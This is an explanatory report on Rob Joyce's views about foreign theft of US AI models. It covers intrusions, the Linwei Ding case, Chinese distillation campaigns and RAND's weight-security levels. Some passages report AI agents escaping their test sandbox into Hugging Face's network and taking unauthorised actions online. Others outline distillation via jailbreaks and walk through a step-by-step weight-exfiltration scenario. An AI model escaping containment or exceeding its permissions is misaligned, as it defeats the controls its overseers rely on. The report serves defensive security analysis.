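# Rob Joyce on protecting US AI models and research from foreign theft

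## What Rob Joyce has said about the theft of American AI

Rob Joyce is an American cybersecurity specialist who spent 34 years at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the US government's most sensitive networks. He was its Director of Cybersecurity until 2024 and now advises companies, including OpenAI. Joyce argues that foreign states, especially China, will try to steal American AI models as they tried to steal earlier American technologies, and that the NSA should share what it knows about attackers with the companies they target. He has said little directly about AI theft. His main statement on it is one answer at a public event in 2023, and most of his later comments about China or AI concern other dangers.

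Joyce led Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit, and served in the White House as Cybersecurity Coordinator and acting Homeland Security Advisor, according to *Rob Joyce*, his Aspen Security Forum speaker biography. He also sat on the Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that studied major breaches. According to the website of his company, Joyce Cyber, the board examined how a Chinese state-affiliated group got into Microsoft's email service in the summer of 2023 and concluded that the intrusion was preventable.

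Joyce left the NSA in April 2024. When OpenAI (2024) set up a Safety and Security Committee that May, it said that he already advised the company on security and that it would consult him to support the committee's work. The announcement does not list him as a member, though the Aspen biography includes the committee in his current work. He also advises Microsoft, is a Cybersecurity Senior Fellow at the consultancy PwC, and in January 2025 became a venture partner at DataTribe, a Maryland firm that, Axios reported, invests in only three young cybersecurity companies a year. The biography also lists his position as security director at Nokia of America and his work with the security firm BlueVoyant.

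These jobs keep him close to the companies he worries about, but they also give him a stake in whether others share his concern. OpenAI would obviously benefit if the NSA shared more intelligence with AI developers, PwC sells security advice, and DataTribe does better when demand for security products rises. These interests don't make him wrong, but his later statements deserve a little more skepticism than his 2023 answer, which he gave as a government employee before taking any of these jobs.

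### What there is to steal

An AI developer has several things worth stealing, some much easier to secure than others. The most compact is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without having trained it. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Andrew Lohn (2026) listed the weights alongside the algorithms, the tacit knowledge that goes into training, and the chips. Research plans are also worth stealing, because a rival who knows which experiments failed can avoid repeating them.

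A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but not its methods. RAND, a policy research organisation, points out that these are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpsed screen. The methods are valuable, as RAND equates improvements in algorithms with roughly a threefold gain each year in effective compute, meaning how much a developer gets out of the same hardware. They also help a thief build the next model, while stolen weights provide a single model that ages quickly.

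### The 2023 answer

At the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, in 2023, host James Lewis asked Joyce how concerned the NSA was about theft of intellectual property from American AI leaders such as OpenAI, and whether it had seen an uptick. According to CSIS's transcript, *A Conversation on Cybersecurity with NSA’s Rob Joyce*, Joyce declined to answer the second question because he could not talk about specific threats, but he offered "a historic lens". He said every game-changing industrial advance had been a target, whether in materials science, chemicals or battery technology, and that China "and others" had tried to take the state of the art and skip the investment behind it. He saw "no reason that there's not a major focus on getting those models", given the capital it took to develop them.

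Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. China and other states have targeted every major American industrial advance.
2. Theft spares them the cost of developing the technology themselves.
3. Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, are a major American advance and cost a great deal to develop.
4. So China and other states are very probably making a major effort to get those models.

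This is an inference from precedent, and the conclusion concerns effort, not success. Joyce did not report a theft, an attempt or a suspect in his answer. He may have known more, but his refusal to discuss specifics is not evidence either way, because an NSA official would refuse in the same words whether the agency knew of many attempts or none. The lack of a publicly known theft would also have been weak evidence against his conclusion. Joyce (2024) told the House Oversight Committee that, after the 2023 email breach, Microsoft still could not say with certainty how the intruders had stolen the credentials they used.

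Joyce's argument depends mostly on its first premise, which he supported by naming fields rather than specific cases. "Every" is surely too strong, but the argument would be nearly as strong if China had gone after only most of the valuable ones. It is harder to settle whether AI in 2023 was yet as worth stealing as batteries and chemicals had been. Lohn thinks it was not. He told the commission in April 2026 that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited "until recently". By his account, that changed when leading models began to offer a tactical advantage, especially in hacking. His main example is Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that China could not try out and so would have to steal to learn what it could do. AI companies had also built up a backlog of thousands of newly found software flaws, which are themselves worth stealing.

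One part of that motive has since weakened. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so a foreign service that wanted the unrestricted version still had a reason to break in. If Lohn is right about the timing, Joyce was right about the direction but some years early.

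Joyce's next answer at CSIS gets less attention but is in some ways more specific. Lewis asked where he would rank the Chinese on quantum technology and AI. Joyce said that they were investing heavily in both and that, with so many researchers, "they're going to get good at it". He thus granted that China would make a good deal of progress without stealing anything. He added that they would also use human spies and hacking to "jumpstart where we have leads". He named only China here, and the first of these two methods could also obtain knowledge that is in employees' heads.

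General Paul Nakasone, who then headed the NSA, gave Congress a similar warning in April 2023. Defense One's *The NSA Is Warning AI Startups* quotes him telling a House Armed Services subcommittee that the agency had already stressed to a number of US companies the importance of securing their intellectual property, because "this will be a target of our adversaries". He did not argue from history or mention China. Defense One named China, reasonably, because he often called it the top state threat to American intellectual property. He also described the targeting as something to come, whereas Joyce thought it was probably under way.

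The two warnings support each other less than warnings from separate institutions would, because Joyce and Nakasone spoke for the same agency and both later went to OpenAI. Nakasone joined its board in June 2024.

### When theft would pay

Joyce's premise about cost can be expressed as an inequality. Suppose an attack costs *C*, succeeds with probability *p*, and saves the thief *V* in development costs when it works. On average, theft pays when *p* × *V* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*V*.

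For *V*, we can use the reported training cost of R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* puts it at roughly $6 million. If a serious break-in costs $1 million, a figure assumed here for illustration, theft pays when the chance of success is above about 17%. The threshold would be lower for a model from a leading American laboratory, because Just Security calls the $6 million a fraction of what those laboratories invest. For a model that cost ten times as much to train, $60 million, a 1.7% chance would be enough.

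A thief can also try more than once. With a 20% chance per attempt, an attacker who keeps trying until one succeeds spends $5 million on average, still less than the $6 million saved, and has about an 89% chance of succeeding within ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). These figures assume that each attempt is independent, but a competent defender will try to learn from the failed ones. Joyce made a similar point at CSIS, where he compared an undisturbed hacker to a footballer with unlimited shots at goal, who eventually scores whatever the goalkeeper does. His answer was to go after the shooter as well as improve the goalkeeping, which in the terms used here means raising *C* as well as lowering *p*.

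*V* is the weak point of the calculation. Training cost overstates the gain if the thief can get something similar for less, for example by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). In September 2026 the NSA and two other US agencies accused Chinese AI companies of distillation on an industrial scale. Joyce's own forecasts also suggest a lower *V*. In an April 2026 post on Joyce Cyber, he wrote that capabilities like those of Mythos would reach adversaries, maybe in six months, maybe in eighteen, and "certainly not longer". He did not say how. If he is right, a thief who takes such a model gains a head start of that length, not the full value of the development work. But a year's lead in hacking might be worth far more to a government than any model's training cost. The calculation also leaves out sanctions, indictments and any other response by the victim's government.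 It supports Joyce's claim that states have a strong incentive to steal, but it doesn't show how often they act on it.

### Later statements, 2024 to 2026

Joyce did not press the point after he left government. In The Cipher Brief's *Former NSA Director of Cybersecurity on Transformative Power of AI* (2024), an interview about AI and national security, he said that the United States held the advantage because the breakthroughs and the leading companies were American, and that it should keep enabling those companies to preserve its lead. He expected industry to lead AI development, rather than a government-driven Manhattan Project, and government, with its five-year budget cycle, to follow. He did not mention theft when asked directly about keeping the American edge or about the risks of AI. The interview still matters to his case because, if industry leads, the most valuable AI sits on private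 networks, and the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers helps protect it only if the agency shares that knowledge with the companies.

Joyce raised theft again in March 2025, when he testified before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In his written statement, *Testimony by Rob Joyce* (2025), he listed theft among China's cyber operations, writing that its hackers "stole the innovations of technological research", but he did not mention AI. Two days later, in a blog post about the hearing, *Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party Hearing 3/5/2025* (2025), he wrote that thefts from American businesses, universities and government agencies "have fueled China's rapid advancements in military technology and artificial intelligence".

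That sentence is Joyce's strongest statement on the subject because he describes thefts that have already happened and their effect. But he doesn't identify what was stolen or from whom, or estimate how much the thefts contributed. He also doesn't say that anyone stole an AI model, so he could be referring to chip designs, research data or software that helped Chinese AI.

Joyce's main point to the committee was that China, after a decade of stealing industrial and military secrets, had moved on to "far more threatening penetrations" of American infrastructure. He meant pre-positioning, which is planting malware in power grids, pipelines and water plants for use in a crisis. Since then, he has returned to this theme more than any other when talking about hostile states. On a panel in July 2025, transcribed in Aspen Security Forum's *Cyber Intelligence* (2025), he called such malware "digital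 explosives". He also noted that America had the leading AI developers, but the problem he raised was how to get their tools to defenders before attackers gained the advantage.

PwC's *Geopolitical risk* (2025), which Rob Joyce wrote that December with the firm's cybersecurity leader, Sean Joyce, cites US and allied agencies to say that hostile states have moved from espionage and theft of intellectual property to pre-positioning. The parts closest to AI theft are its description of large cloud companies as "high-value targets", because whole sectors now depend on a handful of them, and its advice that firms restrict and monitor access to AI systems and training data. A month later, introducing a podcast on his website, Rob Joyce wrote that state cyber threats were "no longer about espionage". *Former NSA Cyber Leaders Warn AI Is Accelerating Offensive Cyber Operations* (Jamison, August 2026)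 reported another warning from him, about AI agents that can find and exploit weaknesses in software.

"No longer about espionage" is probably better read as a ranking of dangers, in the compressed style of a podcast blurb. Joyce's testimony ten months earlier had listed Chinese spying through American telephone networks alongside the sabotage. Taken literally, the line would also contradict his 2023 answer, because states that had lost interest in stealing secrets would have no major focus on getting AI models. But his emphasis has changed. Since 2023 he has spent far more of his time on power grids and software flaws than on stolen AI, which is relevant to anyone who cites him as sounding the alarm about it.

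In his recorded remarks on AI theft, Joyce names China. No testimony, interview or post has turned up in which he accuses Russia of stealing AI. He often mentions Russia, but as the attacker of Ukraine, as a haven for ransomware gangs or, in WWT's *Infrastructure as a Strategic Target of War*, an article he co-wrote in January 2026, as a state that will study how infrastructure fails. Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) pairs the two countries, but it reports an announcement by Nakasone. At CSIS, Joyce called Iran, North Korea, Russia and China "the big four nations" in hacking, so the "others" in his 2023 answer may well include Russia, though he has not said so.

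## How American AI has been taken, and how strong the evidence is

As of December 2026, there is enough public evidence to check Joyce's 2023 answer. That evidence is strongest for distillation, which Joyce didn't mention, and weakest for hacking, his specialty. US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of copying abilities from American models on a huge scale, and a jury found that a Google engineer who had a company in China stole AI trade secrets. But no government or company has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a leading US model.

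### Network intrusion

To steal a model's weights, a hacker needs a way into the developer's network, enough privileges to reach the servers that hold the weights, and time to copy a very large file out unnoticed. The thief then has the whole model and can run it without the developer's safeguards or knowledge. A hacker who gets only as far as email or chat can still collect research plans and methods.

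In the best-known break-in at a leading AI laboratory, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions, The New York Times reported in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, and executives believed the culprit was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The case therefore provides little evidence about theft by states, though it shows that an outsider could get in. Lohn's *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026) also mentions a leak of Anthropic's code that spring but does not attribute it to hackers.

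The security company CrowdStrike (2026), which sells protection against hacking, announced in June that groups linked to China were behind more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology firms. It said they were after AI capabilities China could not build fast enough itself. Because the figure is a share, it doesn't show whether Chinese hacking rose or fell, and "technology firms" covers far more than AI developers. The motive is also partly a guess. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* reports that the company called AI capabilities "likely high-value targets" and thought the hackers also wanted access to their victims' customers. The Washington Times (2026) reported that one campaign, which tried common passwords on many accounts, affected more than 340 US organisations, but it named no AI developer among them.

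Former officials gave the House Intelligence Committee a similar warning in July 2026. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, as saying that China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies". Like Joyce, he was reasoning about what a spy service would want, and the article mentions no confirmed theft of weights.

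A developer may miss a skilled intrusion, or detect it and not disclose it. Lohn suggested that the government might at least require AI companies to report breaches, and described the existing incident-reporting rules in California and New York as generic.

There is no known public accusation that Russia has taken a leading US AI model, by hacking or any other means. Microsoft said in March 2024 that Russian state hackers had accessed some of its source code, but it did not report losing an AI model. Russia also has less reason to take US models than it once did, because anyone can now download and run capable Chinese open-weight models.

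### Insiders

An employee already has the login that a hacker must steal, and often knows which files matter and how to use them. The best-documented AI case involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models. They covered how Google trains its models but did not include the models themselves.

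While Ding was still at Google, a Chinese company offered to make him chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded a firm, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by replicating and modifying Google's technology, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

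In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of all seven espionage counts. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* still describes the theft as "for the benefit of the People's Republic of China", but that part of the verdict no longer stands. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that economic espionage requires a link to a foreign state, while trade-secret theft does not. The judge saw "no indication at trial" that any of Ding's colleagues in China worked with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", Law360's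 *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported.

The seven theft convictions remain. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Miller puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, published on 19 October. That day, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities tied to MiraclePlus, an investor in Chinese start-ups. The law it used covers anyone who takes part in or benefits from a significant theft of American trade secrets, so the sanctions don't contradict the judge's finding about the Chinese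 government.

Ding's case supports about half of what Joyce said. Ding started copying in 2022, so someone was taking American AI research to China by the time Joyce spoke. But Joyce was talking about states, and the motive prosecutors proved was commercial. The Chinese government may still have played some part. Ding applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai authorities, and Lohn counts such programmes among China's ways of acquiring expertise. A state can encourage theft without ordering it by rewarding people who bring knowledge home, but offering rewards is much less than the "major focus" Joyce described.

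### Distillation

Distillation needs no break-in and no accomplice. The taker needs accounts, money for queries and a model of its own to improve. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, describes several ways to use a stronger model in training a weaker one. Put together, they work roughly like this:

1. The developer gets access to the stronger model, the "teacher". Leading American companies don't offer their services in China, so a Chinese developer typically goes through resellers or proxy accounts.
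2. It sends the teacher a great many prompts, chosen to draw out a skill such as repairing software.
3. It saves the answers, along with the reasoning behind them if it can trick the teacher into revealing it, and filters out errors and duplicates.
4. It trains its own model, the "student", to reproduce the saved text. If the student gives the teacher's next word a probability *q*, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce −log *q*, summed over all the words. Raising *q* from 10% to 50% cuts that word's share of the total from about 2.3 to 0.7.
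5. It can then set the student new problems and have the teacher grade the attempts, so that the student also learns by practice.

The student model's developer never sees the teacher's weights. The developer must pay to train the student's own weights, and the student learns only what the prompts drew out of the teacher. The teacher's owner can also monitor the traffic, alter the answers or close the accounts, but these measures don't work against a thief who already has the weights.

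Distillation is an ordinary technique that developers use to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it. The dispute is over companies that use false identities to distill a rival's models.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. MiniMax alone accounted for over 13 million of them. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity, according to Just Security. CNAS cites an estimate that the exchanges with Claude came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. A third of that, 50 to 133 billion tokens, would be about 8 to 21 times the data used to train DeepSeek's R1 by imitation, which Epoch AI, a research group, put at 6.4 billion tokens. That is still a very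 large volume, but CNAS exaggerates when it says that even a third would exceed R1's data "by orders of magnitude".

On 23 April, the White House took up the accusation in a memo to federal agencies. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, he said they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, and used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, to expose proprietary information. He conceded that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported this concession but wrongly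 described the campaigns as "cracking into" American networks.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and said it shortened their timelines and cut their costs.

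On the Chinese state's role, the agencies wrote only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies offered no direct evidence of state direction. The government could have been aware without being involved, since Anthropic had publicly accused three of the six companies seven months earlier.

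SecureWorld reports that the agencies listed GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. Those two models came out after DeepSeek had released R1 and V3, so they can only have helped with later updates. The advisory is also not fully independent of the companies' complaints. For example, it repeats Anthropic's finding that MiniMax turned to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

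The evidence that distillation happened on a large scale is much better than the evidence that Chinese progress depends on it. CNAS reasonably argues that capable firms in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to spend so much on something that didn't work. But it admits that outsiders can't measure the gain, because they would have to train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data. Chinese models do best on the skills that are easiest to distil, such as coding, but those are also the skills a company short of chips would choose to work on.

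Joyce expected China to go after the state of the art and skip the investment, and the agencies describe nearly the same purpose. They also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million for V3 misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. If they are right, the similar figure for R1 understates what it costs to build such a model independently, and the incentive to take one is larger than it looks. The method and the actors fit his prediction less well, since he spoke of hackers and human spies, and the accused are companies that used accounts. He can be called right if "getting those models" includes every unauthorised way of gaining a model's abilities, but there is still no public case of the models themselves being taken.

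### Denials and objections

China rejects the accusations. Its embassy called the April memo's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. That denial doesn't address the account records that American companies describe, but the companies have published only summaries, so outsiders can't check the records themselves.

Xiao Qian, an AI governance scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives a more substantial reply in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*. She argues that distillation is widely used and legally ambiguous, and that American firms have done similar things to one another. In her view, treating it as a security threat lets a few companies decide who gets advanced AI, which raises barriers for rivals and for developing countries. Lohn agrees with her about the law, telling the commission that it was uncertain whether American statutes on hacking,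 copyright or economic espionage prohibit distillation. But Xiao's argument is mostly about how governments should respond, and it doesn't address the charge that companies used thousands of false accounts to get around a seller's restrictions.

CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American developers also face lawsuits from writers, artists and publishers who say the companies copied their work to train models. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, said Anthropic was itself "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replies that American courts can hold those developers to account, and that the government has its own interest in keeping the models' abilities from China's military. The charge of hypocrisy weakens the companies' claim to sympathy but has no bearing on whether the distillation took place.

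### How much China wants American models

Joyce treated the cost of development as reason enough to steal. Lohn called China's incentives to steal "mixed" and thought its motives had been limited until recently. He warned against assuming that China wants what American companies want. By his account, those companies are racing to build the most capable system, whatever the expense, while China is competing for wide adoption with cheap models that are good enough for most jobs. A country with that aim gains less from having the best model. It also has grounds to distrust a foreign one, since developers can hide triggers in a model that change its behaviour. China blocks American AI services, and when Lohn testified it had not bought the advanced American chips that Washington had recently agreed to sell.

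Mahmood (2026), who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee the same month that China's weaknesses in capital, talent and chips increasingly force it to compete by illegitimate means. This is closer to Joyce's view. But a shortage of chips also makes stolen weights less useful, because running a large model for many users takes a lot of computing power.

The disagreement shrinks once the cost and risk of each method are considered. Distillation is cheap and has so far brought few penalties, so even a modest motive is enough. That would explain why Chinese companies were doing it by late 2024, well before the change Lohn describes. Breaking into a laboratory to steal its weights is harder and riskier, and a government would want a better reason to do it, such as getting a hacking tool it can't get any other way. Joyce was probably right in 2023 that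 Chinese organisations would go after American models, but the reason for a state to use its best hackers seems to be newer.

### What a few months are worth

The value of a stolen model depends on how soon the thief could otherwise have had one as good. Lohn put Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders, and Just Security gives an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has since narrowed. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The gap in hacking skills is wider, at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). A thief who took a top model on the day of its release would therefore save roughly three months in general ability and twice that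 in hacking, and would save more by taking it before release.

Moonshot is also one of the six companies accused of distillation, so the three-month gap already reflects any gains it made that way. If American companies stopped distillation, the gap would probably widen, and a stolen file would be worth more.

Joyce's forecast of when adversaries would match Mythos falls in the same range. In a post on Joyce Cyber on 8 April 2026, he gave a window of six to eighteen months, or October 2026 to October 2027. Adding Epoch's average gap to the April announcement of Mythos gives October or November 2026, the early end of that window, though an average gap may be too short for such an unusually large jump. There is no known public report of a hostile state reaching that level, and ten months of the window remain. A post on his site five days later predicted that comparable capabilities would spread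 to open-source models "within months", which would not require theft.

Even if rivals will catch up within a year or so, stealing a model that is good at hacking could be worthwhile, though stealing an ordinary chatbot probably would not be. Joyce's April post lists old applications that nobody has touched in a decade and devices that will never receive another update. A government that got a Mythos-class model six months early could search such systems for flaws and save what it found, and many of those flaws would still be exploitable long after everyone else had caught up.

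## What stronger security at AI companies would require

Joyce has given most of his public security advice to companies and network defenders of every kind, and no known public statement of his explains how to guard model weights. Anything he has told OpenAI as its adviser is private. Most of his general advice still applies to weights, but a developer trying to prevent such a theft would have to get the details elsewhere, mainly from RAND (2024), which worked out what it would take to stop attackers of different strengths.

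### Joyce's general advice

In the 2023 conversation at CSIS, Joyce said that with a little research and perhaps several tries, someone could write an email that would get even him, the NSA's cybersecurity director, to click on a bad link. So a company should design its systems "to assume the humans are human". For an AI developer, that means a hijacked laptop alone must not give an attacker access to the model weights.

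He also wanted cloud services to be secure by default. Providers had often set them up for ease of use, he said, and left customers to secure them. A laboratory that constantly starts new servers could easily leave one open. The basics he named were patching, two-factor login and zero trust, which means checking every user and device even inside the company's network.

Joyce said that hackers working for Iran, North Korea, Russia or China almost never connect directly to their targets. They rent servers under false names or take over devices inside the United States. Blocking Chinese addresses will therefore stop very few of them, so a developer needs to watch what a connection does once it is inside its network.

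At the RSAC security conference in March 2026, Joyce told defenders to get exceptionally good at the basics and to use AI agents to attack their own networks. He argued that attackers would run the test anyway, so the only question was who would get the results. A Cloud Security Alliance briefing that he contributed to the next month also recommended egress filtering, which blocks data from leaving for unapproved destinations. Egress filtering is the most directly relevant of these measures to protecting model weights, because a thief has to get a very large file out of the network.

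### AI agents as insiders

In an August post, *AI agents*, Joyce (2025) warned that companies often give wide permissions and access to sensitive systems to agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. He wrote that a misaligned, misconfigured or compromised agent could become "the ultimate insider threat", working across many systems at machine speed without tiring.

AI developers are more exposed to this than most companies because they use agents to write code and run experiments. An agent that launches training runs may need similar access to a researcher's, and a hacker who takes control of the agent gets that access too. A cautious developer would give each agent its own account, with permissions for the current task only and no way to read the weights file. In a later post, *The Age of Agents Has Already Begun*, Joyce described keeping agents accountable as a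 hard problem that includes constraints, monitoring and "graceful shutdowns".

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke out of their isolated environment and into part of the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The breach counts against Joyce's claim in his 2025 post that agents "do not break protocol because they were never designed to question it". Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026) reports that Joyce called the breach a "watershed moment". He compared it to the Morris Worm, which disrupted thousands of computers in 1988, for its effect on how people think about infrastructure, not for the damage. He also admitted that he had expected language models to help hackers mainly with phishing and fake media, "and boy, was I wrong".

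The incident matters for protecting model weights because the controls that keep an agent inside a research network are largely the ones that keep files inside it, though his comments, as Nextgov reported them, did not concern stolen weights. The problem also extends beyond one company. Britain's AI Security Institute found that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

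Joyce's new advice that August was to install security updates on internet-facing devices immediately, without testing them first. He would rather risk an outage than leave a vulnerability open to extortionists. That is sensible for a laboratory's outer defences, and it needn't endanger a costly training run, because the machines that hold model weights shouldn't be exposed to the internet.

Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, cites calmer experts who think familiar security and policy measures can largely control the risks. They differ from Joyce more in tone than in what they propose, since most of his recommendations are also familiar. It is harder to say whether ordinary measures are enough against a state.

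### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others. It listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff and staging armed break-ins. It defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker a system could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and adds more.

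| Level | Attackers | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys, monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, approval by more than one person, interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat programme |
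| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights while in use |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The scale also covers only model weights, so a developer could reach SL3 and still lose design documents like those Linwei Ding took from Google.

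If Joyce is right that China has a "major focus" on getting American models, a leading developer needs at least SL4. That level is meant to defend against operations that a top state can carry out more than 100 times a year. A laboratory needs SL5 if a government makes it a top-priority target.

RAND also recommends independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through any one layer. The chance of getting through all of them is 25% with two layers, about 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. But these figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's account opens all eight, the attacker's chance is still 50%.

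### Following one attempted theft

Suppose that state hackers want a model whose weights fill two terabytes. Here is how the defences would meet them, assuming that the hackers find a way past each one:

1. They send a researcher a convincing link, and she types her password into a fake login page. Her hardware security key (SL2) makes the password useless on its own. The hackers return with an unknown software flaw and take over her laptop while she is logged in.
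2. They search the laptop for weights and find none, because the company keeps them only on servers (SL2).
3. They use her account to request access to a server. She probably isn't among the few people with permission, and if she is, a colleague must also approve the request (SL3). Suppose the colleague takes it for routine work and agrees.
4. The hackers can now put questions to the model, but the interface offers no way to download it (SL3). They need a flaw in the interface itself, which the developer has kept small and simple so that there is less to attack.
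5. They find a flaw and read the server's memory. Confidential computing (SL4), in which the hardware keeps data encrypted while working on it, leaves them with unreadable numbers unless they also get the key.
6. They get the key and start sending the file out. A hardware limit on outgoing data (SL4) slows them down and gives the monitoring team time to notice.

A bribed employee wouldn't need the email or the laptop, but would still face the second approver, the restricted interface and the limit on outgoing data. The insider programme is meant to catch such a person earlier, and at SL4 it includes occasional tests of employees' integrity.

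The limit on outgoing data works because a model's weights are far larger than its answers. At one gigabyte a second, a thief could copy out two terabytes of weights in about 33 minutes. A server that writes 10,000 tokens a second, at roughly four bytes each, needs to send only 40 kilobytes a second. At that rate, the same theft would take about 579 days. A thief might shrink the file to a quarter of its size by storing the numbers less precisely, and finish in about 145 days. That is longer than the best closed models' three-month lead in general ability, but shorter than their lead of six to seven months in hacking.

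RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both groups could be right. A service with a thousand such servers sends 40 megabytes a second in total, enough to copy out the whole file in about 14 hours, so a single limit for the whole service would do little to prevent theft. Each server needs its own limit, and a thief must be unable to combine what the servers are allowed to send. Limits could also disrupt the work of researchers, who sometimes have good reasons to move weights in bulk.

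The experts agreed much more about confidential computing. They saw it as a major improvement that would be feasible soon, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

### What OpenAI has done

Many of RAND's experts believed that organisations had already adopted many of these measures, especially at the lower levels, but in 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. Outsiders can't easily place a company on the scale, partly because publishing a full description of its defences would help attackers. OpenAI is a useful case because Joyce advises it and it has had to explain itself since July 2026.

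OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Joyce as a consultant, and gave it 90 days to make recommendations. The company then adopted the committee's proposals in five areas, including "enhancing security measures" and independent oversight. According to TIME, chief executive Sam Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, with Nakasone among the members. Altman's departure matters for security because he also runs the business, which bears the cost of any delay. Joyce's influence on the proposals is unknown.

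After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) said it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". It also deactivated and encrypted the research model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. These steps directly protect the model's weights, though the company had never intended to release it.

The plan in OpenAI's later technical report goes further. The company now requires high-risk model code to run in isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, and it is hardening the services those machines can still reach. It is adding decoys that raise an alarm when touched, a measure RAND places at SL3. It is also working towards having AI agents continuously attack its own systems, much as Joyce recommended in March.

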